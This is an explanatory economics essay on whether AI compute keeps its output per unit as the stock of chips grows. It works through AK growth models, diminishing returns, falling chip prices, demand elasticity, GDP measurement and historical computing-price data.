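# Does output per unit of compute stay constant as AI compute grows?

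## The growth model behind self-financing AI

Computing power, or compute, is the main physical input to modern artificial intelligence (AI). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines it as specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. AI companies divide their compute among several jobs. Training is the long computation that fits a model, the program at the core of an AI system, to large amounts of data by adjusting the model's internal numbers. Inference is running a finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing software. Companies also use compute for research, including experiments on how to build the next model and work on safety. These jobs compete for the same chips, and only inference brings in money directly.

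AI companies can use revenue from inference to buy more chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which more capable AI raises output, higher output pays for more compute, and more compute makes AI more capable. Output in their model can be a country's gross domestic product or a single AI company's revenue. They consider it self-evident that the loop is already running at the company level.

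When AI earnings are spent on more chips, growth can speed up, hold steady or die away, depending largely on how much an added chip earns when many others are already running. If the millionth chip earns as much as the thousandth did, AI can fund its own expansion at a steady rate. Growth slows if each new batch earns less than the last, unless something offsets the decline, such as cheaper chips. Some models of a rapid AI-driven economic takeoff assume that earnings per added chip stay constant.

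### Constant output from every unit

Economists call the constant case the AK model, after its equation:

Y = AK

K is the number of units of compute installed at a given time. Y is the yearly output of all those units, which we can treat for now as money the owners receive. A is the yearly output of one unit, and it stays the same however large K becomes. Economists often express the relationship between compute and output as the output elasticity of compute, written α, which is the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by 1 percent and everything else stays the same. In the AK model, α equals 1.

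The growth rate follows directly. Suppose the owners put a share s of yearly output into new compute, a new unit costs p dollars, and a fraction δ of the stock wears out each year. The owners spend sAK dollars and receive sAK/p new units, while they lose δK old ones. Dividing the net gain by K gives the growth rate of the stock:

growth = (s × A ÷ p) − δ

The growth rate does not depend on K, so a stock of a thousand units grows at the same percentage rate as a stock of a billion. This is why the AK model produces exponential growth without any improvement in technology.

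In one example, a unit costs $50,000 and yields $40,000 a year. Its owner reinvests half the yield, and 20 percent of the stock wears out each year. A stock of 1,000 units yields $40 million, of which $20 million buys 400 new units, while 200 old ones wear out. That leaves 1,200 units, which yield $48 million the following year and grow to 1,440. The stock keeps growing by 20 percent a year and is ten times as large after about twelve and a half years.

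The growth rate is the difference between two larger numbers, so a small change in the yield causes a proportionally larger change in growth. If the yield fell by a quarter, to $30,000, growth would halve to 10 percent. At a yield of $20,000, reinvestment would only replace the units that wear out, and the stock would not grow.

Real companies can also raise money from outside. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) has separate terms for the reinvested share of operating profit from AI products and for external finance, which has a cost and a borrowing limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. For a stock with the same price and wear as in the example to grow that fast on its own earnings, each unit would have to return $125,000 a year for reinvestment, about three times its entire yield. Lenders and shareholders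 would have to supply the difference. Fast growth in the number of chips is therefore weak evidence for the AK model, since investors can finance it for years in expectation of future earnings.

### Where the model comes from

In the growth models that economists relied on until the 1980s, each addition to capital per worker yields less than the one before, and output per person stops growing unless technology improves for reasons outside the model. Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, dropped the assumption of diminishing returns. He treated knowledge as a form of capital whose marginal product, the output that one more unit adds, can rise as knowledge accumulates. Growth in his model can speed up over time, although diminishing returns in research itself cap the rate. This goes further than Y = AK, in which returns to capital are constant, so Romer's paper is better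 described as a precursor to the AK model than as its first statement.

In *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, Rebelo (1990) used the linear equation and compared it to models from the 1930s and 1940s by the economists Knight and Hagen, in which "everything is capital". He acknowledged that his colleagues usually dismissed the equation because labour plays no apparent role in it and land does not appear at all. He answered that growth can continue without end, even if some goods depend on land, as long as the economy has a "core" of capital goods whose production needs nothing in fixed supply, either directly or at any earlier stage.

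For AI, this condition means that machines can produce chips, power plants and the factories that supply them without running short of human labour, sites or minerals. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) expects something close to this once AI can do all the cognitive work that people do and robots can do the physical work. Machines then add directly to the supply of labour and accumulate "in the spirit of Romer (1986)-style AK-models". *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) had earlier described the same feedback loop, in which more capital brings more output, which brings more capital.

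Ordinary capital has shown diminishing returns. Romer (1990) retreated from his earlier claim after finding that higher investment tends to go with a lower marginal product of physical capital. He concluded that investment might still encourage some technical progress, but apparently not enough to offset the diminishing returns. His data come from economies in which machines worked alongside people and could not replace them, so they do not settle what happens when capital does the work itself. Given his findings, though, anyone who applies the AK model to AI needs a reason why compute should differ from earlier machinery.

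Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that even an economy in which machines cannot replace workers comes close to Y = AK if it saves so little that capital is the scarce input. Idle workers are then available to operate each new machine, so output rises in proportion to the number of machines. Once capital is plentiful, labour becomes the limit and output no longer rises in proportion to capital. A small compute stock could be in the same position, so constant returns over the first few doublings would not show that they last.

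### When each added unit yields less

The usual way to write diminishing returns is to put an exponent on the stock:

Y = BK^α, with α below 1

When output is Y = BK^α, with B constant and α below 1, average output per unit is Y/K = BK^(α−1), which falls as the stock K grows. Marginal output, the output that one more unit adds, is the derivative αBK^(α−1), or α times the average. With α = 0.7, one more unit adds 70 percent as much output as the average unit produces. In the AK model, average and marginal output are equal.

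If α is 0.7 in the example, and each unit still yields $40,000 at the start, then by the time the stock has doubled, output per unit has dropped to about $32,500 and growth has slowed from 20 to 12.5 percent. At five times the original stock, growth is below 5 percent. A tenfold stock produces only about five times the original output, because 10^0.7 is roughly 5, so each unit yields about $20,000. The half that is reinvested buys 0.2 of a new unit, which is just enough to replace what wears out, so growth stops.

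If α is below 1, growth at a fixed chip price always ends, but the stock can grow a great deal first if α is close to 1. In the example, growth stops when output per unit has halved. This takes a fourfold increase in the stock with α = 0.5, a tenfold increase with α = 0.7, about a thousandfold increase with α = 0.9, and about a millionfold increase with α = 0.95. With α = 0.95, a tenfold expansion would lower output per unit by only 11 percent, which would be hard to tell from no decline in noisy company data. A modest failure of the AK assumption would therefore rule out endless growth, but a forecast for the next few years could still hold.

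Average output determines how much money the existing stock generates, and so how many units the owners can afford, while marginal output determines whether another unit is worth buying. Once the stock has grown tenfold, the average unit yields $20,000, but one more unit adds only $14,000. After $10,000 for wear, this leaves $4,000 on a purchase of $50,000, a return of 8 percent before interest, compared with 36 percent at the start. Investors could therefore stop wanting more units while the existing stock still generates enough money to buy them.

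Published figures nearly always allow an estimate of the average yield per unit of compute, but rarely of the marginal yield. The two can differ greatly. If a company has 1,000 units earning $40,000 each and adds 100 that earn nothing, the marginal yield is zero, but the average falls only 9 percent, to about $36,400.

### Falling prices of compute

The calculation so far has used a constant price of $50,000 per unit. If the price instead halves to $25,000 by the time the stock has grown tenfold, the $10,000 reinvested per unit again buys 0.4 of a new unit. Since 20 percent of the stock wears out, it grows by 20 percent, the same rate as at the start. Growth is unchanged because cheaper chips have halved the price of a unit, which offsets the halving of its earnings from diminishing returns.

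The general rule comes from asking when this cancellation can continue. The stock grows at a constant rate if output per unit and the price per unit fall equally fast. When the stock grows at rate g, output per unit, which is proportional to K^(α−1), falls at rate (1 − α)g. Let the price fall at rate h. Setting (1 − α)g equal to h gives

g = h ÷ (1 − α)

Output grows at α times the growth rate of the stock. With α = 0.7, a price decline of 6 percent a year supports yearly growth of 20 percent in the stock and 14 percent in output. These rates compound continuously, but small ones are close to ordinary yearly percentages.

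The stock also tends towards this path. If it grows faster than h/(1 − α), output per unit falls faster than the price of a unit, so reinvestment expands the stock by a smaller proportion and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the reverse happens. The long-run growth rate therefore does not depend on the reinvestment share s. Reinvesting more raises growth permanently in the AK model, but with α below 1 it only leads to a larger stock, and long-run growth depends on progress in making chips cheaper.

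Trammell and Korinek derive the same result in different notation and apply it to a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's model, the cost of effective capital halves every two years, which he meant as a cautious approximation to Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double in efficiency about every two years. While machines serve only as equipment for human workers, output grows at 4.3 percent a year. Once machines are cheap enough to take over the workers' role as well, output grows at 45 percent a year. Hardware improves at the same pace before and after this change. Growth jumps because accumulating capital plays a larger part in production, which acts like a rise in α.

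The formula is very sensitive to α. If the price of compute halves every two years, the stock of compute can double every year at α = 0.5 and quadruple every year at α = 0.75. As α approaches 1, the growth rate given by the formula rises without limit. In an AK economy, where α = 1, the growth rate keeps rising over time as hardware prices fall, because p shrinks in the growth equation while A stays constant. Trammell and Korinek note that only the fixed supply of land keeps Hanson's model from behaving like this.

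The model also applies to ordinary machinery. *Can Technology Improvements Cause Productivity Slowdowns?* reports, from the economist Robert Gordon's data, that the price of investment goods fell by an average of more than 3 percent a year relative to nondurable consumer goods and services. With α at one third, a conventional value for capital as a whole, a 3 percent decline supports growth of about 4.5 percent in the capital stock and 1.5 percent in output. This crude estimate is of the right order for a modern economy, and *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, 1997) attributes most postwar American growth to better and cheaper capital goods. An AI economy would grow by the same mechanism, with a much larger h and perhaps a larger α.

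Growth in the stock can affect h, so h should be treated with some caution. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a cost of expansion that rises more than proportionally with the speed of investment, to reflect bottlenecks in chip supply. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, suppliers of compute and power charge more as demand rises. In both models, buying chips faster than factories can make them raises the loop's own costs. Growth can also make capital cheaper relative to consumer goods. In Rebelo's two-sector model, capital goods reproduce themselves at a constant rate while consumer goods need land, so growth in the capital stock makes the relative price of capital fall at exactly (1 − α)g.

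Falling prices also reduce the value of chips already owned, by 6 percent a year on top of the 20 percent lost to wear. Once the stock has grown tenfold, an extra unit costs $25,000 and adds $14,000 a year, or 56 percent of its price. After subtracting wear and the fall in price, about 30 percent remains. The return was the same at the start, when a unit cost and earned twice as much, so on this path investors still have an incentive to buy chips as well as the ability to pay for them.

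### Output per what?

Whether output per unit of compute stays constant depends on the unit. Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, and describe the capacity of a stock in FLOP per second. One can also measure a stock by its number of chips, its electrical power in gigawatts, or its cost at current prices. The table continues the example with α = 0.7 and a price that halves each time the stock grows tenfold. Each unit stands for a fixed number of FLOP per second.

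| | Start | Stock × 10 | Stock × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units installed | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Price of a new unit | $50,000 | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| Yearly output of the whole stock | $40 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Cost of replacing the stock at current prices | $50 million | $250 million | $1.25 billion |
| Yearly output per unit of FLOP capacity | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
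| Yearly output per dollar of compute | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |

Output per FLOP falls by three quarters, while output per dollar stays constant. Other units would give different results for the same history. If, by the middle column, every chip in the stock performs four times as many FLOP per second as a chip did at the start, output per chip has doubled. If the new chips also do four times as much computation with the same electricity, output per gigawatt has doubled too. Two people may therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether returns to compute are diminishing because they measure compute in different units.

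*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) measures AI capital in FLOP per second, with a separate price for each unit of capacity, and defends this against the more common practice of adding up capital in money. FLOP per second is the better measure for studying how computation turns into results, since a chip performs the same arithmetic whatever its owner paid. For reinvestment, however, output per dollar matters, because owners receive dollars and pay for new chips in dollars. The growth equation contains A only in the ratio A/p, the yearly output per dollar of compute at today's price. The reinvestment loop keeps its pace if this ratio holds, even though each FLOP earns less every year, and slows if the ratio falls, whatever happens to output per chip or per gigawatt.

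The price has to be the current one, because what an owner paid for old chips affects the accounts and any debts but not how many new chips next year's earnings will buy. *GATE* uses a single constant depreciation rate for physical failure and obsolescence together, and sets it well above the rate for ordinary capital. But when a better chip appears, a working chip loses only market value and keeps its FLOP per second. If capital is measured in FLOP, the depreciation rate δ should therefore cover failed chips and those that owners scrap, perhaps to free scarce electricity for newer chips. If it is measured in dollars, δ must also cover the fall in price.

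Output per dollar can stay constant even if the AK assumption is false. In the table, α is 0.7 throughout, and the constant 80 cents results from diminishing returns combined with cheaper hardware. An economy with α = 1 and a fixed chip price would show the same 80 cents. If chips stopped getting cheaper, this AK economy would keep growing at 20 percent a year, while the economy in the table would slow and eventually stop growing. Telling the two economies apart requires knowing how output per FLOP has changed, as well as output per dollar.

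Algorithmic efficiency, written E, is the amount of AI work of a given quality that one unit of physical compute delivers, so the total amount of AI work is Q = E × K. Programmers raise E by finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Korinek reports an estimate that E grew about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms act much like cheaper chips because both lower the hardware cost of a unit of AI work, which falls at rate h + e when E grows at rate e. If output depends on the amount of AI work with exponent α, AI work can then grow at (h + e)/(1 − α). Both h and e are assumed rates, and the formula leaves out the cost of the research behind them.

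Output per unit of AI work can fall while output per chip does not. Suppose a chip completes one million tasks a year at four cents each and earns $40,000. Its owner then installs a better program, so the chip completes two million tasks a year, and the price per task drops to two cents. The chip still earns $40,000, enough to buy as many new chips as before. Whether the price drops by exactly half depends on how many more tasks customers buy when tasks become cheaper.

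## Work done, value created and revenue earned per unit of compute

In a small economy, households buy 1,000 contract reviews a year. A lawyer reads each lease or job offer, points out the risky clauses and charges $500. An AI service then starts doing the job equally well for $5. Households now buy 100,000 reviews a year, because many people who used to sign without reading can afford a review. Whether output has grown, and by how much, depends on which of four measures is used.

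Work done, Q, is the number of tasks completed at a given quality, and it has risen a hundredfold. Revenue, the price times the number sold, is still $500,000, so revenue per review has fallen to a hundredth of what it was.

Value to users is the most they would pay for what they receive. The part above the price is their consumer surplus. Someone who would have paid $60 for a review and pays $5 gains $55. Households in this example spend $500,000 a year whatever the price, so at price P they buy 500,000/P reviews. Their total gain is the area under this demand curve between $5 and $500, which is 500,000 × ln(100), or about $2.3 million a year.

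Measured real GDP is statisticians' estimate of the economy's final output, adjusted for price changes. It can differ from each of the other three.

Work per unit of compute can be estimated without data on value. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed calculated that half an hour on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip commonly used as a unit of compute, did as much as one hour of expert human work. This applied only to software tasks that models could already solve. Milkweed started from AI companies' prices, at which an hour's worth of human work cost about $6, half the hourly price of an H100 from Amazon's cloud service. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that AI companies charge roughly what their compute costs.

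Economists use surveys to estimate how much AI is worth to its users. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up all AI tools for a month. The average answer among users was $98 in 2025 and $124.50 in 2026. Multiplied by twelve months and by the number of adult users, 98 million in 2025 and 115 million in 2026, this comes to $116 billion and $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives $183 billion for July 2026. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate of $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue from generative AI for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google.

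These surveys leave little doubt that value and revenue differ widely, but they cannot show whether additional compute is worth as much as existing compute. They measure the value of having any access at all, and a person who would want $100 to give up AI for a month might pay nothing for one more answer. Responses also varied widely around the average, with half the users in 2026 willing to accept $11.40 or less.

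### Revenue when work becomes cheap

In the contract example, the rise in sales exactly offsets the fall in price. The general case depends on the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If ε is the same at every price, the demand curve is

Q = cP^(−ε)

where c is a constant that reflects the size of the market. Solving for the price gives P = (Q/c)^(−1/ε). Multiplying by Q gives revenue:

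R = PQ = c^(1/ε) × Q^(1−1/ε)

Revenue is therefore proportional to Q^(1−1/ε). Revenue per unit of work is the price, which is proportional to Q^(−1/ε). With ε = 2, ten times the work brings in about 3.2 (√10) times the revenue, so each unit of work earns about a third as much as before. The table shows what happens when households that bought 1,000 reviews at $500 buy 10,000 instead.

| ε | Price at which households buy 10,000 reviews | Total revenue | Revenue compared with the start |
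|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5 | $50,000 | 0.1 times |
| 1 | $50 | $500,000 | the same |
| 2 | $158 | $1.58 million | 3.2 times |
| 5 | $315 | $3.15 million | 6.3 times |

If the amount of work rises in proportion to compute and we measure output as revenue, the output elasticity of compute, α, is 1 − 1/ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. An α of 0.7 requires an ε of about 3.3, and an α of 0.95 requires an ε of 20. The AK assumption, α = 1, requires an infinite ε, meaning buyers would take any amount of extra work at the same price. Even an ε of 5 is hard to believe over a large price range, because cutting the price of a review from $500 to $5 would raise sales from a thousand reviews to ten trillion.

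People who expect AI revenue to keep growing often cite the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that coal consumption rose after Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for each task (Fortune, 2026). The modern version is the rebound effect, in which people run a more efficient machine more because it is cheaper to run (Michigan Public, 2025). If better software lets each chip do twice the work and the price of a task halves, buyers want 2^ε times as many tasks, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Those tasks take 2^(ε−1) times as many chips, so the rebound raises total chip use if ε is above 1.

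Fortune reports that the price of a token, the small unit of text by which AI companies price their output, has fallen more than 90 percent since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls this an example of the Jevons paradox. The two figures cover different periods, and the models also improved, so the figures can't be used to estimate ε. If spending had doubled over the same period in which the price fell by 90 percent, customers would be buying twenty times as many tokens, and each token would earn a tenth as much. The Jevons argument gives good reason to expect total revenue to rise when ε is above 1, but not to expect revenue per unit of work to stay constant.

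Revenue per unit of compute also depends on algorithmic efficiency, E. Replacing Q with E × K gives

R/K ∝ E^(1−1/ε) × K^(−1/ε)

With ε above 1, better algorithms raise revenue per unit of compute, while a larger stock of compute lowers it. The two effects cancel when the continuously compounded growth rate of K is ε − 1 times that of E. At the rates already quoted, 3.3-fold a year for the stock and 2.5-fold for efficiency, they cancel if ε is about 2.3. With ε = 2, revenue per unit would fall by about 13 percent a year. This calculation assumes a fixed demand curve, so it would be too pessimistic if AI gained abilities that people wanted to pay for.

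### Valuing a chip at an engineer's wage

Another way to value compute starts from the wage of the person it could replace. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in a 2026 blog post that an H100 running an AI as good as a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year. He put this at 15 times the spot price, the going rate for short-term rental, which implies a current rent of about $1.90 an hour. His conclusion needs four premises:

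1. AI can do the whole job of a software engineer.
2. One H100 runs it fast enough to match one engineer.
3. An extra engineer is still worth over $250,000 a year when millions of these chips are at work.
4. The owner of the chip collects all of that value as rent.

Patel's statements about the AI's ability and speed are assumptions about the future. The assumed speed may be too low, since a chip can work day and night.

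A reader of Dwarkesh Patel's post objected that it treats value as price. An H100 may produce work worth $250,000, but competition between AI companies should push its rent towards the cost of the next-best alternative. Current AI work supports this objection. In Milkweed's figures, an hour of expert software work cost about $144 in wages but $6 in compute, so a buyer using AI paid about 4 percent of the wage. Part of the gap exists because people still have to choose, explain and check each task, which a complete AI engineer would also do.

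Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel* episode that users have so far kept most of the value AI creates. For example, he believes the trading firm Jane Street makes far more from AI output than Anthropic makes in profit by selling it. The host added that compute sells for a quarter or less of what Anthropic can earn with it.

Rent can come close to value if chips are scarce, because renters outbid one another until the rent equals the value of the least valuable task that still gets a chip. Patel relies on such scarcity, as he expects AI companies' compute to grow only about threefold a year while AI's usefulness grows faster. Even so, the rent would depend on the value of that last task, not on what the average engineer produces.

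Patel also considers the objection that ten million extra engineers would lower the value of each one. He replies that the same argument about people would be the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. Economists generally hold that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run, because specialisation and innovation make labour more valuable. He concedes that an increase this large and sudden might have a different effect.

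Extra workers can find something useful to do, but their wages may still fall. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes this point with a standard production function. In a competitive market, the wage equals the marginal product of labour. If AI workers multiply while factories, roads and technology stay the same, each extra worker adds less output and the wage falls. Growth in other capital, or faster innovation, can offset this.

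Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* assumes that output is proportional to labour to the power 0.6, with other capital and technology fixed. Adding ten million AI workers to an American labour force of 160 million then raises GDP by about 4 percent, and doubling the labour force raises it by about 50 percent. The same formula makes the wage proportional to labour to the power −0.4, so it falls by 2 percent in the first case and 24 percent in the second.

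Ten million AI workers who could take any job would therefore barely change the wage, as Patel expects. But if they could only write software and they doubled the number of engineers, engineers' pay would fall from $250,000 to about $177,000, assuming demand for engineering had an ε of 2. A tenfold increase in the number of engineers would cut it to $79,000.

The number would keep growing past ten million, however. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) puts American AI compute in 2025 at the equivalent of 10.7 million H100s, about three times as much as in 2024. Three more years at that pace would bring it to about 330 million, twice the American labour force. If each chip ran one AI worker able to do any job, the wage formula would reduce the $250,000 to about $160,000, and to about $73,000 after two further years. Even $73,000 is more than four times the rent that Patel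 started from. The objection therefore rules out a constant yield per chip, but rents could still rise substantially if AI can do nearly every kind of work.

The comparison with immigration is weakest on speed. Wages hold up when investors add buildings and equipment as fast as the labour force grows. Investment can keep pace with the American population, which grows by about two million a year, but it can't triple the country's factories and roads every year. Another reader of Dwarkesh Patel's post pointed out that, unlike AI workers, immigrants are consumers. That difference matters less, because the owners of the chips receive what the AI earns and can spend or invest it.

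The lump-of-labour reply also leaves out the supply of chips. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), Steven Byrnes contrasts two well-supported principles. Growing populations find productive work, which suggests that AI labour will stay expensive. Manufacturers respond to high prices by making more at a lower cost, which suggests that it will become cheap. Both principles apply because AI labour runs on manufactured chips, so its price depends on whether profitable uses or chips multiply faster. A chip that cost $50,000, as in the earlier example, and rented for $250,000 a year would pay for itself in about ten weeks, giving manufacturers a strong reason to build more. Patel expects compute to become cheap again eventually, so his figure describes what a chip might earn during a shortage.

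### How cheaper AI enters real GDP

To measure real growth, statisticians divide spending by a price index. In the example, spending on contract reviews is unchanged and the price has fallen by 99 percent, so the real output of reviews has risen a hundredfold. The effect on GDP depends on whether reviews are weighted at the old price or the new one. If the economy also produces an unchanged $99.5 million of other final goods and services, real GDP grows by about 50 percent at the old price, because the 100,000 reviews would be worth $50 million. At the new price, the original 1,000 reviews were worth only $5,000, and growth is about 0.5 percent.

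A chained index compares neighbouring periods and updates the weights each time. If the price falls gradually, reviews keep a 0.5 percent share of spending throughout and real GDP rises by about 2.3 percent, which matches the households' gain of $2.3 million. American statisticians use a chained Fisher index, which takes the geometric mean of the growth ratios at old and new prices. If the whole fall came between two measurements, this index would show growth of 23 percent. For a product that gets cheaper this fast, the result depends heavily on how often statisticians measure its price.

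Korinek and McKelvey built a chained Fisher index for AI from the prices of the cheapest models at each level of performance. The price per token fell by about 97 percent a year, but answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so they estimate that the effective price of AI output fell by 94 percent a year. Spending on compute rose 142 percent in 2025, to $219 billion. Adjusted for the fall in price, that implies about 39 times as much inference output as the year before. Since compute roughly tripled, work per unit of compute rose about twelvefold, while spending per unit of compute fell by about a quarter.

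These figures are rough. Korinek and McKelvey calculate spending from chip rental rates, which they hold constant for each type of chip, and assume that half of all compute goes to inference, so they do not observe revenue directly. They measure quality by test scores, which may not track usefulness. They also estimate that the AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 at current prices but $31 trillion at 2023 prices. The second figure is more than the whole American economy produced in 2023, and nobody would have bought that much AI work at 2023 prices. They calculate that the quality gains could have added at most 2 percentage points to real GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025, if the gains had passed fully into final products.

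Official statistics may miss much of this. When a company buys a contract review, GDP counts only the final product that the company sells. Statistical agencies are also cautious about adjusting prices for quality, and regard price declines of 20 to 30 percent a year as exceptional. Brookings' *Counting AI* adds that they often use general price indices for software, which miss the improvement when a company adds AI to an existing program and charges the same price. Most of what firms spend on building models and reorganising work around them counts as a running cost rather than investment, so measured productivity can fall before it rises.

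GDP falls when a tenant who used to pay a lawyer $500 asks a free chatbot instead, even if the advice is just as good. Social Europe's *Unpaid Work in the AI Age* describes how digital tools have already moved tasks such as travel planning from paid professionals to unpaid users. GDP also handles new products badly, as Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* explains, using work by the economists Philip Trammell and Charles Jones. A price index needs an earlier price for comparison, so if statisticians treat AI contract review as a new product, the index never includes the price drop from $500 to $5.

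Weak GDP figures could also mean that AI has not yet changed much. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that measurement errors are large enough yet to change the headline figures, but they expect the errors to matter more if AI begins to replace labour across the economy.

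### Which measure decides reinvestment

How much an AI company can finance from its own business depends on its revenue per dollar of compute, after running costs. The value that customers keep helps the company only if it later brings in more customers or allows a higher price. A small company can double its sales at the going price because it hardly affects the market, so its revenue may rise in proportion to its compute even when the industry's does not. If all its competitors expand too, the price falls for everyone. A company that dominates its market has to allow for the effect of its own expansion on the price. If the elasticity of demand is ε, one more unit of work adds only (1 − 1/ε) times the price to its revenue, so extra work reduces revenue when ε is below 1.

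When the price of AI work falls, buyers gain what sellers give up, so the economy as a whole does not lose from the price change in itself. Reinvestment depends on how much real output the economy can turn into chips, data centres and power plants. Neither value to users nor real GDP measures this exactly. In the contract example, households are $2.3 million a year better off, but they still spend $500,000 on reviews, so they have no more money to invest than before. The extra capacity to build chips is the lawyers' time, which was worth $500,000 a year and is now free for other work, minus the resources the AI service uses. More reviews would add to that capacity only if they saved money or labour elsewhere.

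Korinek and McKelvey compare the AI sector to an island that sells work to the rest of the economy and buys chips and electricity from it. As AI work gets cheaper, the sector has to sell more of it to pay for each chip. The economy as a whole can still add compute faster if some of the cheap work goes into designing chips, running factories and building power plants, so that each new chip takes fewer other resources to make.

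## What happened to the value of a computation as computers multiplied

Economists have tracked what buyers paid for computation as computers multiplied over the decades. In a competitive market, the price of a computation tends towards the value of the least valuable use that anyone still pays for, so these prices show how the value of a unit of computing changed as the supply grew.

### The fall in price since 1850

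Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and performance figures for 253 devices, from adding machines to desktop computers. He measured how many standard computations each device could do per second, on a scale where a person calculating by hand does one per second. That person takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

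He timed early machines on addition, rated mid-century computers with formulas that combine speed and memory, and used suites of test programs for later ones. He calculated the cost of a computation from operating costs and the cost of owning the machine, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, 10 percent interest after inflation and 10 percent depreciation.

In 2006 prices, a million computations cost about $500 by hand in 1850 and $0.00000000006 by computer in 2006, a fall by a factor of about seven trillion. Nearly all of the fall came after the mid-1940s. The price had been falling by only a few percent a year until then, and has since fallen by between 25 and 52 percent a year, depending on the decade. The table uses Nordhaus's figures for the median machine of each period. Its last row is only approximate because it multiplies speed by cost.

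| | 1940s | 1960s | 1980s | 2000–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computations per second | 1,670 | 2.9 million | 150 million | 839 billion |
| Cost of a million computations | $25.70 | $0.034 | $0.000047 | $0.00000000014 |
| Cost of 2,000 hours of computing | $310,000 | $710,000 | $51,000 | $830 |

Nordhaus warns of large errors in the figures from before 1945. His test programs also do not reflect the economic importance of different tasks, and he leaves out software and data networks. But other price series show a similar trend. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four and found that the number of instructions per second that a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s. Measured in FLOP, the tenfold increase took 7.7 years. Several of these series share early data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

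Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022. They matched the test scores of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers, with the chips' release prices. They did the same for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI, using theoretical speed instead of test scores. They report the declines as base-10 logarithms, which convert to these ordinary percentages:

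| | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in price, CPUs | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| Yearly fall in price, GPUs | no data | 28% (from 2006) | 17% |

The 3 percent for CPUs is an average of very different results. For work that a chip can split among many processing cores, the price still fell by 9 to 11 percent a year after 2015, but it rose for single tasks heavy in floating-point arithmetic. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar uses may partly explain the rise.

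### From price to value

Falling prices alone do not show diminishing returns. Engineers made computers cheaper, and people then bought far more of them and used them for less valuable work that had not been worth the higher price. To test the AK assumption, we need to know how total spending changed as the quantity of computing grew.

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, gives the necessary figures for American consumers' purchases of information equipment between 1990 and 2012. Treating his yearly averages as continuously compounded rates, the calculation is as follows:

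1. The price fell by 21.1 percent a year relative to other consumer prices. Over 22 years this is a factor of e^(0.211 × 22), or about 104.
2. The share of consumer spending that went to this equipment rose by 4.7 percent a year, which is a factor of e^(0.047 × 22), or about 2.8.
3. The quantity bought therefore grew about 290-fold (2.8 × 104) relative to total consumption.

Between 1990 and 2012, the amount of equipment consumers bought rose 290-fold, but the share of their spending that went to it rose only 2.8-fold, so the share spent on each unit fell by 99 percent. For each unit to keep its 1990 value, the total share would also have had to rise 290-fold. A product that started with more than about a third of a percent of consumer spending would then have needed more than all consumer spending by 2012.

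Computers in the country's capital stock followed a similar course. The quantity of computers per unit of business output rose about 18-fold between 1990 and 2012, based on Nordhaus's growth rates. Their share of the value of all private fixed assets, which include buildings and machinery, fell from 0.7 to 0.5 percent. If the value of all these assets kept pace with output, each unit of computing was worth about a twenty-fifth as much in 2012 as in 1990.

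Firms in 2012, as in 1990, bought a computer only if they expected it to earn back its price plus a return, so a dollar spent on computers did not lose value the way a computation did. Firms would follow this rule whatever the output elasticity of compute was.

Comparing two extremes gives a rough upper limit on that elasticity for the whole postwar period. In 2002, Americans bought about $1.2 trillion of information technology, or 11 percent of GDP. Suppose that all of this money bought computation, although much of it paid for telephone service and other things, and that spending in the 1940s was only $1 million a year, about the cost of running three of the machines in the first table. Spending would then have grown about 1.2-million-fold, while the price of a computation fell by a factor of about 190 billion. The quantity of computation would have grown by the product of the two, about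 2 × 10^17. Spending therefore rose roughly as the 0.35 power of quantity, since ln(1.2 × 10^6) ÷ ln(2 × 10^17) is about 0.35.

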